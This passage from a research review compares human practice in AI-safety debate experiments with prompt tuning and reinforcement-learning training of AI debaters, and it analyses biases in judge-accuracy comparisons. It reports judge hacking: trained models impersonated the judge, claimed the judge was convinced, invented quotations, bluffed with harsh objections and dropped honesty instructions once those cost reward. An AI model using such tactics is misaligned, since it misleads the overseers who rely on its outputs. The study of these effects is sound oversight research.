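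A human debater could do something similar by writing sixteen speeches and trying them all on a friend. The friend would have to think very much like the judge, though, because the scoring model in these experiments was GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the main model judge. When GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts debated GPT-3.5-Turbo with one, it won 77% of the time before GPT-4-Turbo. Before Claude 2.1 it won 73%, and before GPT-3.5-Turbo 64%. The advantage therefore carried over to judges that hadn't picked the drafts, but it was largest with the one that had. (GPT-3.5-Turbo was a weak judge that separated good debaters from bad ones less sharply in general, which accounts for some of the difference.)

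From the first session, selecting drafts with a scoring model gives the debater close knowledge of its judge that a person could get only through repeated meetings. But that knowledge is in the scoring model, and it doesn't grow. Generating more drafts doesn't help indefinitely either. GPT-4-Turbo was no more persuasive with 32 drafts than with 16, perhaps because the researchers had also raised the randomness of its sampling.

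Debate's lead over consultancy also depends partly on the number of drafts, which the researchers choose. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers in consultancy were more persuasive.

### The experimenters practise instead

Researchers revise a prompt much as a debater practises. They watch the model lose, work out why, change something and see whether it wins more often. They put what they learn in a text file, which the model receives at the start of every later session.

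When revising their prompts, Khan and colleagues acted as judges without knowing the answers, and soon noticed that the debaters repeated quotations, ignored their opponents and misused the markers for quotations. They ran tournaments between prompts, with 291 questions in each match. The largest improvement came from letting the model write private notes before each argument. Claude 2.1 also conceded less often when its side of the conversation began by confirming its assigned answer. However, rewording a small part of the adviser's prompt made the model concede on an additional 3% of questions. Some improvements worked for Claude but not for GPT-4-Turbo, so the researchers ended up revising prompts with both models at once.

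With the first prompts, the judge also gave invented quotations as much weight as verified ones. After the researchers added explicit instructions about the verification system, it began to discount quotations that had failed the check. In a human judge, this kind of learning might appear as accuracy rising over time, but here it appears as a new version of the prompt.

The revisions continued after human judges joined. The researchers introduced new debater or adviser prompts for at least four of the seven practice batches in late 2023. They also changed the debating model once and the scoring model several times. The debater used in the test had no memory of this practice, so it would count as a beginner if experience were measured by remembered sessions. But its prompt and the method for selecting its arguments came from weeks of human trial and error.

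Such lessons may also pass from one study to another. Khan and colleagues found it useful to stop debaters from ending with "In summary", which wasted words. Three years later, Carro and colleagues' debater prompt forbids closing paragraphs that begin with "In summary" or "In conclusion". Carro's team may have noticed the problem independently, since anyone who reads a few of these debates probably would. If they did take the advice from the earlier study, their debater received another team's lesson through its prompt.

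Human debaters also bring earlier practice that isn't included in session counts. But the New York students had practiced a different kind of debate, with different rules and judges, whereas researchers revise a prompt for the exact task on which they will test the model.

### A lightly tuned debater and a heavily tuned one

GPT-4 in New York had much less of this help. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have optimised its prompt heavily enough. The printed prompt contains two different limits on quotations, one of about 50 words per turn, calculated from the human limit, and a later one of 250 words. More rounds of testing might have caught this.

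| | GPT-4 in New York | GPT-4-Turbo in the test by Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Two, with full stories | None |
| Private notes before each argument | No | Yes |
| Drafts per argument | One | 16 |
| Human judges' accuracy in debate | 78% | 88% |
| Human judges' accuracy in consultancy | 80% | 78% |

In the first practice batch, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 with the 32,000-token limit, as in New York, and took the first argument it wrote. Judges who read those debates were already right at least 86% of the time, so the tuning that followed, including the newer model, the 16 drafts and the revisions made during those weeks, can't account for most of the ten extra points in debate. Most of the gap may instead come from the prompts that the team had written before the first batch, the selected judges or the fixed three rounds. Chance may also have contributed, since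 the New York figure has a standard error of more than four points.

Better prompts would not necessarily raise the judge's accuracy. Both debaters get the same prompt apart from their assigned answers, so better advice also helps the one defending the wrong answer. A poor prompt can even make a protocol look more accurate than it is. If a model concedes whenever it has to defend a wrong answer, the judge will always be right, but we learn nothing about how the judge would do against a debater that tries to win. Khan and colleagues therefore chose prompts by how often the debaters won rather than by how often the judge was correct. The New York judges probably caught GPT-4 arguing for wrong answers so often partly because its prompts had not been tuned this way.

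### When the model behind the name changes

Researchers often use models that run on a company's servers, and the company can replace the version behind a general name such as "gpt-3.5-turbo" with a newer one. The model may then perform differently partway through a study even though the researchers have changed nothing. This is more like replacing a human participant than like a participant learning. Researchers can reduce the risk by using a dated name, which refers to one particular version, as Jwa and colleagues did with the version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025.

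Khan and colleagues specified a dated version of GPT-4-Turbo but only the general name for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For the main comparison with model judges, they report running debate on 10 January 2024 and consultancy on 26 January. There is no sign that any model changed in those 16 days, but if GPT-3.5-Turbo did, its results for the two protocols came from different judges.

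## How reinforcement learning differs from human practice

Worked examples, notes and best-of-N all leave a debater's weights unchanged, but the original debate proposal was to change them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training debaters by self-play on a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A human would decide which debater gave the most true and useful information. OpenAI compared the idea with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself.

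Reinforcement learning for debate, like human practice, consists of arguing many times and doing more of what worked. The two differ in the number of debates, the kind of feedback, the range of strategies tried, how far the lessons carry over to new topics, and whether the judge learns too.

### One training loop

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the same kind of reading questions as the New York experiment. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on transcripts of the New York students' debates and of GPT-4 debates from the study by Khan and colleagues. The model therefore began by imitating people who already had some practice. For a judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on the human verdicts from the same two studies, mainly to make its probabilities more reliable.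 After that they left the judge alone. The loop then went like this:

1. Two copies of the model receive the same story and question and argue for opposite answers. The researchers pick one copy as the learner.
2. At each of its two turns, the learner writes two versions of its speech, and the debate continues separately from each. One debate therefore has four endings.
3. The judge reads all four finished debates and gives a probability that the learner's answer is correct. An opening speech gets the average score of the two endings that followed from it.
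4. The researchers adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the better-scoring version of each pair.

The size of the difference matters as well as its direction. If the two versions earned scores of r₁ and r₂, the training aims for this preference between them:

target preference for version 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

Scores of 0.80 and 0.50 give a target of 89%, while scores of 0.80 and 0.75 give only 59%, so a narrow win changes the weights less. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The model is not given the correct answer, and its reward is how strongly the judge believed it.

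Human debaters in New York were scored on the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to their side. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a model on this logarithm, but it won only 41% of its debates against the model trained on the probability itself.

### What training did to the judge's accuracy

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when copies of the trained model debated each other than when copies of the untrained model did. The reported p-value is below one in a million. Four points on 433 test questions is only about 17 questions, so one debate per question couldn't produce a p-value that low. The test presumably pools several debates on each question, which aren't fully independent. Still, the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* described an earlier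 attempt to train debaters that found no significant increase in judge accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant. It became more persuasive, with the judge accepting its answer about half the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. They then presented the consultant's speeches in three ways to see where debate's advantage came from. These are averages over versions of the models from different points in training:

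| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer in separate sessions, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, written without seeing the other side | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers, with a chance to reply | 77% |

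Seven of the nine points come from giving the judge a case for each answer. Replies may account for some of the remaining two, but judges were just as accurate in single-turn debates, which allowed no replies, as in two-turn debates. The researchers found little sign that refutation affected verdicts, although it is central to the theoretical argument for debate. The New York students rebutted each other from their first sessions, so a model can practise for thousands of debates without learning a skill that people already have when they start.

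The debater did learn to use evidence. After training, it quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultant seemed to quote less, though that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge the speeches. Debaters' win rates with the two judges were closely correlated (0.98), while the correlation for consultants was 0.51. Apparently, more of what the consultant learned was specific to the original judge.

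### The number of debates

Two teams reported training debaters on mathematics problems in 2026. Kenton and colleagues used Google's Gemini models. The other team, whose work they discuss as concurrent, used Alibaba's Qwen models. The table compares these training runs with one person's practice in New York.

| Who practised | Amount of practice | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| New York participant, as a debater | About 16 debates | 154 debates × 2 debaters ÷ 19 people |
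| New York participant, including consultancies as adviser | About 21 sessions | (308 + 96) ÷ 19 |
| New York participant, as a judge | About 22 sessions | 413 ÷ 19 |
| Debater trained by Arnesen and colleagues | 5,008 debates with 20,032 endings | 1,252 questions × 2 sides × 2 rounds of training, with 4 endings each |
| Debater in the Qwen experiment | About 51,200 debates | 512 per training step × 100 steps |
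| Debater trained by Kenton and colleagues | Not reported | |

The New York figures assume that all 19 people shared the debating and the judging equally. They also leave out the pilots and the students' earlier years of competitive debating, and the model figures leave out everything the models learned before debate training.

A person who took part in 16 debates every seven months would need about 180 years to complete the 5,008 in the training run. The difference in learning is smaller than those numbers suggest, because a person learns much more from each debate. A student who hears why the judge changed sides may argue differently the next day. In the training run, a single debate changes the weights very slightly, and all 5,008 raised judge accuracy by four points. The coached debaters discussed earlier changed their habits after about 25 conversations.

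### A score instead of an explanation

The New York debaters got comments from the judge and from one another, whereas a model in training gets a numerical reward. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one copy of the model wrote a solution to a problem and another copy criticised it. A weaker model then judged eight times whether the solution's final answer was correct. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the writer, for example, the writer got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

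A numerical reward doesn't show what convinced the judge, which can make learning slow. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. A human debater in that position could read the judge's objections and respond to them.

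But rewards can also override explicit instructions when the two conflict for long enough. The critic's standard prompt told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, because conceding earned it nothing. Replacing this prompt with one that told the critic to argue against the solution made no difference. The researchers also told the writer to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but in the version without a critic it had stopped after about a fifth of the training, and accuracy reached roughly its usual peak. People can also learn to ignore rules that lose them points, but a student may follow a rule out of conscience even when breaking it would win.

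### Strategies that a person might not try

Reinforcement learning keeps any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour a human debater would dismiss as silly. When Kenton and colleagues trained the writer without a critic, it began to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments after 30% of the training, and almost all did after 60%. With a weaker judge, the writer announced in one such comment that the judge was convinced. The writer also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. A human debater might think of pretending to be the judge, but would expect a human judge to find it ridiculous and might never try it.

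A model doesn't automatically try a wide range of strategies, though. It can learn only from speeches it already produces occasionally, and Arnesen and colleagues deliberately kept their model close to one that imitated earlier debates. Michael and colleagues warn that debaters trained to be helpful and honest may be artificially weak when they have to deceive. Strong dishonest strategies might then not appear until systems are much more capable, and honest debaters would not yet have learned to counter them.

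To see whether learning continued, Kenton and colleagues had writers and critics from different points in training play each other. Writers kept improving against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and critics kept improving against the same writer until about 25%. The New York study was too small to provide this sort of learning curve. The curve can't show whether the two sides had approached the best possible play or had just stopped finding anything better.

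### Carrying lessons to new questions

Kenton and colleagues trained models on half of their mathematics problems and tested them on the other half. They compared training with a judge to training on the correct answers, which gives an approximate upper limit on what a judge could achieve. The model trained on correct answers earned much more reward on the training problems than on new ones. This gap was much smaller for the models trained with a judge, so what the judge rewarded on the training problems also tended to earn reward on new ones.

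Kenton and colleagues repeated this with only a fifth of the training problems. The model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than before, while the judge-trained model's reward on new problems fell less. They conclude that learning to convince or fool a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas geometry and number theory problems take different skills to solve. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model habits that it then uses everywhere.

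People can also carry tricks from one debate to another. A debater who finds that confident language impresses judges can use it in any debate. A person can also notice that a trick depends on the subject and not use it elsewhere. But there is hardly any evidence on how well debating skills transfer for people or models, because the New York debaters and the trained models all stayed with one type of question. The study of coached debaters even tested them on the same proposals again.

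### What a debate opponent changes

The strongest evidence that an opponent reduces judge hacking during training comes from Kenton and colleagues, who compared a writer trained with a critic to one trained without. They froze the judge in both cases. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the writer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
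|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training with a critic raised the writer's accuracy (not the judge's) from 72.6% to 74.7%, about 45% of the way to the upper limit of 77.3%. After its peak, the writer trained alone got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose, while the one trained with a critic stayed near its best. Kenton and colleagues consider this difference more important than the two-point gain. Without correct answers to check against, a developer can't tell when to stop training.

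To measure the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Here RA and WA are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and RR and WR are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects:

coefficient = (RA × WR − WA × RR) ÷ √[(RA + WA)(RA + RR)(WR + WA)(WR + RR)]

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts all 70 along with 25 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 75%, but the correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the solutions' correctness is only 0.35. This coefficient fell steadily in the runs without a critic but held up for much longer with one.

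The judge's behavior also changed, although its weights were fixed. In the runs without a critic, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The text it had to read caused this change, which would look like fatigue in a human judge. With a critic, the judge continued to check the solution step by step.

Part of the contrast may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the writer to solve problems. After the same number of steps, the writer had therefore been under less pressure to find the judge's weaknesses. Slower learning can't easily explain the higher peak, or why the writer's late solutions showed none of the impersonation. The evidence for the higher peak comes from three runs without a critic and four with one, and the researchers acknowledge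 that their statistics overstate the certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Researchers also haven't settled how much the critic's own training contributes. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic with frozen weights was no better than no critic, and they concluded that the two sides have to train together. They also cite another team's best-of-N experiments, in which critiques helped but optimising the critic added little.

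### When the critic fools the judge

The Qwen team also kept its judge fixed. Solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, as Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both note. It attacked solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they contained a mistake. In the version with more turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and denounced it only in the last speech, when the writer could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

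A writer can improve while the judge gets worse, partly because training compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the misled judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn four times as much reward on average, so the weights move towards them. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong solution teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

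Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results partly to the questions. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, so the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to give it room to improve. But the two teams' critics were more alike than the headline results suggest. When critiques had no word limit, the critic in the Gemini experiment won on almost every problem by writing at great length, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. For their main results, they limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution.

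Weakening the judge made this worse. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its reply to under fifty words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution. Letting the writer reply restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the stronger judge, although the writer used capital letters and made accusations of its own.

Kenton and colleagues tolerate a critic that bluffs as long as the writer's solutions improve. When the system is used, they keep only the writer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, which makes sense if the aim is to train a better writer. In the New York experiment, by contrast, people judged debates to find out which answer was correct, so a critic that persuaded them to reject correct answers would have ruined the result.

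### Whether people find less than training does

Optimisation might break a protocol that survives a few months of human debating. New York participants defended few wrong answers and couldn't try two versions of a speech on the same judge, whereas training does this thousands of times. People can discover general methods of misleading a judge if that is their job, as the team at OpenAI did. The New York accuracy of 84% is therefore weak evidence of what would happen against a debater optimised to win.

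However, experiments with trained debaters so far don't show that optimisation always finds something worse. Arnesen and colleagues' judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, on the same type of question as in New York. Their model was small, they trained it for only two rounds, and it never became good at refutation. A longer run with a stronger model might produce better lies, better rebuttals, or both. The tricks in the mathematics experiments were mostly crude, and a competent student debater could have thought of any of them.

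### Whether people would be fooled as often

A trick that works on a judge with fixed weights can keep working throughout training. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. Human judges can learn from experience, so experiments with frozen judges may exaggerate how much judge hacking there would be if people did the judging.

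How much a person would learn depends on whether they can see the trick. Somebody who read ten solutions in a row that claimed the judge was already convinced would probably notice the pattern without being told any answers. A judge model with fixed weights has no memory of the earlier solutions. A person would also become less impressed over time by a critic that finds a catastrophic flaw in every solution, just as New York judges developed tactics against GPT-4.

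A false claim that a step is missing is harder to learn about. It looks exactly like a valid objection, and a judge who believes it finds out only if someone reveals the answer. Even then, learning may be slow. If a trick appears in one debate out of ten, fools the judge half the time, and has to be exposed three times before the judge becomes suspicious, that takes about 60 debates on average, nearly three times as many sessions as a New York participant judged. One training step in the Qwen experiment used 512 debates, so the debater could have moved on to another trick long before the judge became suspicious. In practice, judges often won't get the answer. A judge would also learn little beyond general distrust from an argument whose mistake even experts can't locate.

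Judges also need to recognise that they are facing the same opponent. Someone hired to label a few debates from each stage of training would meet a slightly different debater each time. In the study by Carro and colleagues, each person judged a single debate, so the improvement it found doesn't show whether people would stay accurate against a debater trained on their verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues expect developers to have an older model judge its successor for an entire training run, while people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, which is more than people can read quickly. If developers do train models this way, experiments with frozen judges don't exaggerate the danger.

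### Updating the judge during training

Michael and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2023. Human judges would receive calibration training and regular feedback, and developers would train a model judge on their verdicts. The model judge would supply the rewards faster than people could. People would continue to judge new debates, and to learn from doing so, as the debaters improved and training moved to new subjects. Developers would keep retraining the model judge on these new verdicts.

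The amount of human work looks manageable. Judging 1% of the debate endings that Arnesen and colleagues generated would have taken about 200 human verdicts, half as many as the New York team collected. Timing the work is harder, because labels collected in advance can't cover tricks the debater hasn't yet learned. Judging random samples would also waste effort while a new trick is still rare, so people would have to look for suspicious debates.

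Human verdicts can correct the model judge only where people are right and the model is wrong. If a trick fools both, retraining on human verdicts reinforces the error. Michael and colleagues therefore suggest that the judge could learn from known answers, from the probabilities human judges assign, or from a mixture of the two. But a capable judge trained on known answers may learn to answer from its own knowledge and pay less attention to the debate. Human judges also become familiar with a subject over time, which makes them less suitable as stand-ins for someone who knows little about it.

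Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than updating the reward model to keep working as systems become more capable, because the model being supervised also helps the judge, and that help improves as the model does. They didn't compare the two methods, and a developer could use both. None of the three groups (Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen team, and Arnesen and colleagues) updated the judge while debaters were training, so no one has yet measured how much judge hacking updating it would prevent.

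Another proposal is to use several different judges, on the theory that a trick that exploits one judge's systematic errors may fail on others. Carro and colleagues found that groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence, improved from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No method of combining model judges produced a significant improvement. None of these debaters had been trained against the group of judges, so the experiment doesn't test whether such a group would resist hacking.

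Updating a judge partway through would also complicate training. In the second round, Arnesen and colleagues started again from the model that had only imitated transcripts and trained it on the scored speeches from both rounds. If the judge had changed between rounds, the first round's scores would still have rewarded arguments that no longer persuaded the updated judge. The researchers would have had to score those debates again, whereas a person can simply stop using an argument that no longer works.

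## How these changes bias comparisons, and which designs help

When a study runs debates before consultancies, practice and fatigue can bias the comparison. The size of the bias depends on how fast people learn and whether practice with one protocol helps with another. A simple model can give a rough estimate of it.

The model uses log-odds instead of percentages. If p is the probability of a correct verdict, the log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A probability of 50% corresponds to 0, 75% to 1.1 and 86% to 1.8. On this scale one can add several influences together without the total ever passing 100%:

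log-odds of a correct verdict = judge's skill + protocol effect + g × ln(1 + n) − fatigue

Here n is the number of sessions the person has already judged, and g is how fast people learn. The logarithm means people learn the most in early sessions. With g = 0.3, a judge who starts at 70% would reach 82% after eight sessions but only 85% after 20.

A fair comparison requires judge skill and practice to cancel when one protocol's log-odds are subtracted from the other's. Skill cancels if the same people, or equally skilled ones, judge both protocols. Practice cancels if judges have the same average experience under both, learn equally fast under both, and gain as much from an earlier session whichever protocol it used. If consultancies come later, judges have more experience in them than in debates. If consultancy takes more learning than debate, the result holds only for judges with as much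 practice as those in the experiment, even when the order is perfectly balanced.

Practice can also change the gap in percentage points, even when its effect cancels in log-odds. A protocol effect of −0.7 in log-odds lowers 95% to 91%, 86% to 75%, and 69% to 52%. A study of beginners may therefore report a larger gap than a study of experts, even if the protocols differ by the same amount in log-odds.

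### What practice could have done to the New York result

In the New York study, Michael and colleagues began collecting debates between people in February 2023, developed consultancy in June, and added GPT-4 to their software in July. They attributed this staggered schedule to limits on engineering and on people's availability, and to their own lack of foresight. The participants also changed, and some worked much faster than others.

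In a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges, an average judge had an 86% chance of reaching the correct verdict in debates between people (log-odds of 1.8). Switching to consultancy with a human adviser lowered this to 75% (a change of −0.7 in log-odds, p = 0.0487). The team also checked whether some stories or questions were easier than others. If so, verdicts on the same story should have varied less than verdicts in general, but they rarely did, and then only slightly.

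Neither check includes the number of earlier sessions. To see how much this could matter, suppose that g is 0.3 and that the average debate came after eight earlier sessions, all of them debates. Suppose that the average consultancy came after 20, of which 17 were debates and three were consultancies. These numbers are invented, and so is the value of g. If skill is general, all the earlier sessions count:

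consultancy effect at equal experience = −0.7 − 0.3 × ln(21 ÷ 9) ≈ −0.95

If skill is specific to a protocol, only earlier sessions under the same protocol count:

consultancy effect at equal experience = −0.7 − 0.3 × ln(4 ÷ 9) ≈ −0.46

| Assumption | Relevant earlier sessions, debate | Relevant earlier sessions, consultancy | Consultancy effect | Consultancy accuracy if debate is at 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
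| No correction | | | −0.70 | 75% |
| Skill is general | 8 | 20 | −0.95 | 70% |
| Skill is specific to a protocol | 8 | 3 | −0.46 | 79% |

The direction of the bias therefore depends on transfer, or how much practice with one protocol improves performance with another. If skill is general, the consultancy judges had an unfair advantage and the study understated the benefit of debate. If skill is specific to each protocol, they were beginners at consultancy and the study overstated the benefit. In this example, the two errors cancel if judging a debate improves a judge's skill at consultancy about 30% as much as judging another consultancy would.

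A correction of this size would also change the statistical conclusion. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.36. With the same standard error, the p-value would be about 0.01 for an effect of −0.95 and about 0.2 for an effect of −0.46.

The result doesn't depend much on the invented session counts. If every judge had done eight debates in a row and then five consultancies with human advisers, which is close to the real averages, the same calculation would give about −0.97 and −0.58. The result depends more on g. The crowdworkers who improved by four percentage points over at least 50 short tasks had a g of about 0.09 at most, and most of their improvement came later than a logarithmic curve predicts. If g were 0.09, consultancy accuracy at equal experience would be 74% or 76%, so the bias would be only about one percentage point in either direction.

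New York judges probably learned faster than that, but even a g of 0.3 would have been hard to notice. A judge would be about four points more accurate in the last four of eight debates than in the first four, and the study had too few debates to detect a difference smaller than about twelve points. The lack of a visible learning curve is therefore weak evidence that practice didn't matter.

The limited evidence about transfer doesn't settle the direction of the bias. The team worked out separate tactics for consultancy, which suggests that at least part of the skill was specific to one protocol. But judges could use other lessons under both protocols, such as how the stories usually work and how little a short quotation proves.

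### Practised advisers and later opponents

Many of the human advisers had also spent months arguing for assigned answers in debates before they gave their first consultancy. If that had made them better at misleading judges, it would have lowered accuracy in consultancy and made debate look better by comparison. In debates, a more practised opponent offsets at least some of a debater's improvement. The model would need another term for the adviser's practice, negative when the adviser argues for the wrong answer and positive when the adviser argues for the right one.

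The order of the debates also affects what the study can show about stronger debaters. Michael and colleagues compare people with GPT-4 and conclude that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Judges were six points more accurate in debates between people than in debates between copies of GPT-4. But the GPT-4 debates started five months later. If judging skill carries over from human debaters to GPT-4, judges in the GPT-4 debates had an advantage, and the real difference between the two kinds of debater is larger than six points. If judges had to learn how to handle GPT-4 from scratch, the real difference could be smaller.

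The comparison between debate and consultancy with GPT-4 is less exposed to this problem because the team added both conditions at about the same time. There was no significant difference between them. But GPT-4 debated poorly, so this comparison can't replace the one with human debaters and consultants.

Fatigue biases the comparison in the opposite direction from practice. If judges had lost interest by summer, they would have judged the later consultancies worse, which would exaggerate debate's advantage. With the values above, a loss of 0.25 would cancel the benefit of twelve more sessions of general practice. Practice is probably the larger concern, because studies of skilled workers mostly find little or no decline over a shift. But those findings may not apply to a loss of interest over months, which nobody measured here.

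### When consultancy comes first

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) ran the protocols in the opposite order. Judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued in both protocols. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

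All 68 judges started with consultancies, judging 6.6 each on average. The researchers then chose 51 of them for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning, and these 51 judged 8.8 debates each on average.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 68 | 51 of the same people |
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Accuracy before the session | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy after the session | 60.0% | 70.1% |

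Both the order and the selection favour debate. If each judge did seven consultancies and then nine debates, the average consultancy came after three earlier sessions and the average debate after eleven. If skill carries over between protocols and g = 0.3, the extra practice adds 0.3 × ln(12 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.33 to the log-odds in debate. The measured gap between 60.0% and 70.1% is 0.45 in log-odds, so practice could account for about three-quarters of it. With the crowdworkers' g of 0.09, practice would account for about a fifth. If skill is specific to a protocol, practice would account for very little of the gap under either value, because the judges had done almost as many consultancies as debates.

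Some other results suggest that practice isn't the whole explanation. Among judges with sceptical views, accuracy was only 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultancy, or about 0.21 in log-odds. A general practice effect of 0.33 would mean that debate made these judges less accurate than consultancy did, which is possible but would be surprising. Among judges with mainstream views, the gap was 15.2 points, more than a practice effect of this size could produce. However, the difference between the two groups may be due to chance, since a direct test gave p = 0.13.

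Judges' accuracy before each session is a partial check on selection. It was only about two points higher in the debate phase, so the chosen 51 weren't much better informed about COVID-19 than the full group. But the researchers had chosen them for how they engaged with arguments, and people can be good at that without knowing more about the disease. Rahman and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by fitting regression models that allow for differences between participants, but these models leave out the session number.

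Their experiments with model judges help here, because a model with fixed weights gains nothing from earlier sessions and can't drop out between phases. Debate was more accurate than consultancy with every kind of model judge they tried. The largest gap was 19 points, for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Order can't have caused these gaps, so debate probably had a real advantage with this material. It is still uncertain how much of the gap between debate and consultancy was real for human judges, since people and models can respond differently to the same arguments.

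Judges can also carry information from one claim to another. The researchers gave each judge up to 15 claims related to questions the judge had answered in an initial survey, so one person's claims were often about similar subjects. Someone who learned about studies of masks in a consultancy might use that knowledge in a later debate about masks. This would improve the results for debate even if the judge's skill at weighing arguments hadn't changed.

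### One judgement per person

Carro and colleagues used each judge only once, which avoided practice and carry-over. They name this as one of the main differences between their experiment and the one by Rahman's team. Each of the 507 judges they analysed chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, such as supersonic aircraft or lab-grown embryo models, then read or took part in a three-round session with Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

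| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The improvement in debate was significant (p = 0.028), but the small decline in consultancy was not. The two protocols corrected wrong answers equally often, but debate led far fewer judges to give up right ones. Consultancy raised judges' confidence more without making them more accurate. People may learn to avoid these mistakes after a few sessions with an adviser who turns out to have been wrong.

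A significant change in one group and no significant change in the other doesn't establish that the protocols differ. Comparing the groups directly gives different results depending on the measure. Accuracy after the session was 8.9 points higher with debate, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.24 from the reported figures). The improvement was 18.8 points larger with debate, which is less likely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.03, before any correction for multiple tests). However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

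Part of this initial difference comes from who was in each group. Before the session, the researchers asked people about the topic in general, for example whether anyone had ever built supersonic aircraft. In the consultancy group, 48 of 80 people (60%) had the right general belief, compared with 47 of 92 (51%) in the debate group. If each group had been split evenly between right and wrong beliefs, accuracy after the session would have been about 57% with debate and 46% with consultancy. This 11-point gap could still be due to chance.

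Using each judge only once removes practice effects, but the comparison then depends on the two groups of judges being alike. Random assignment to protocols makes them alike on average. Carro and colleagues describe random assignment to questions within each topic. Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour across their five conditions, and they adjusted it during the study. This suggests that they recruited for each condition separately. If so, the people who judged consultancies may have differed from those who judged debates in ways that their answers to a question about supersonic aircraft don't show.

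The design also needs many judges. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in New York, 84% against 74%, researchers would need about 255 judges for each protocol. With 92 judges in one protocol and 80 in the other, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more in final accuracy. They also have to recruit more people than they analyse. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people but excluded more than a quarter, some for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly, and others at random to balance the groups. Each remaining judge had to learn the rules but made only one judgement.

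### Beginners and experienced overseers

A study with one judgement per person tests only beginners, while people who oversaw AI systems as a job would have experience. Testing only beginners would do little harm if experience helped equally under every protocol, because the protocol that worked better for beginners would then also work better for experts.

There is reason to doubt that it does, because good questioning matters more in consultancy and people could plausibly learn it. Suppose that beginners are right in 70% of debates and 60% of consultancies, but that g is 0.1 for debate and 0.3 for consultancy. These are invented numbers again:

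| Earlier sessions under the same protocol | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 60% |
| 8 | 74% | 74% |
| 100 | 79% | 86% |

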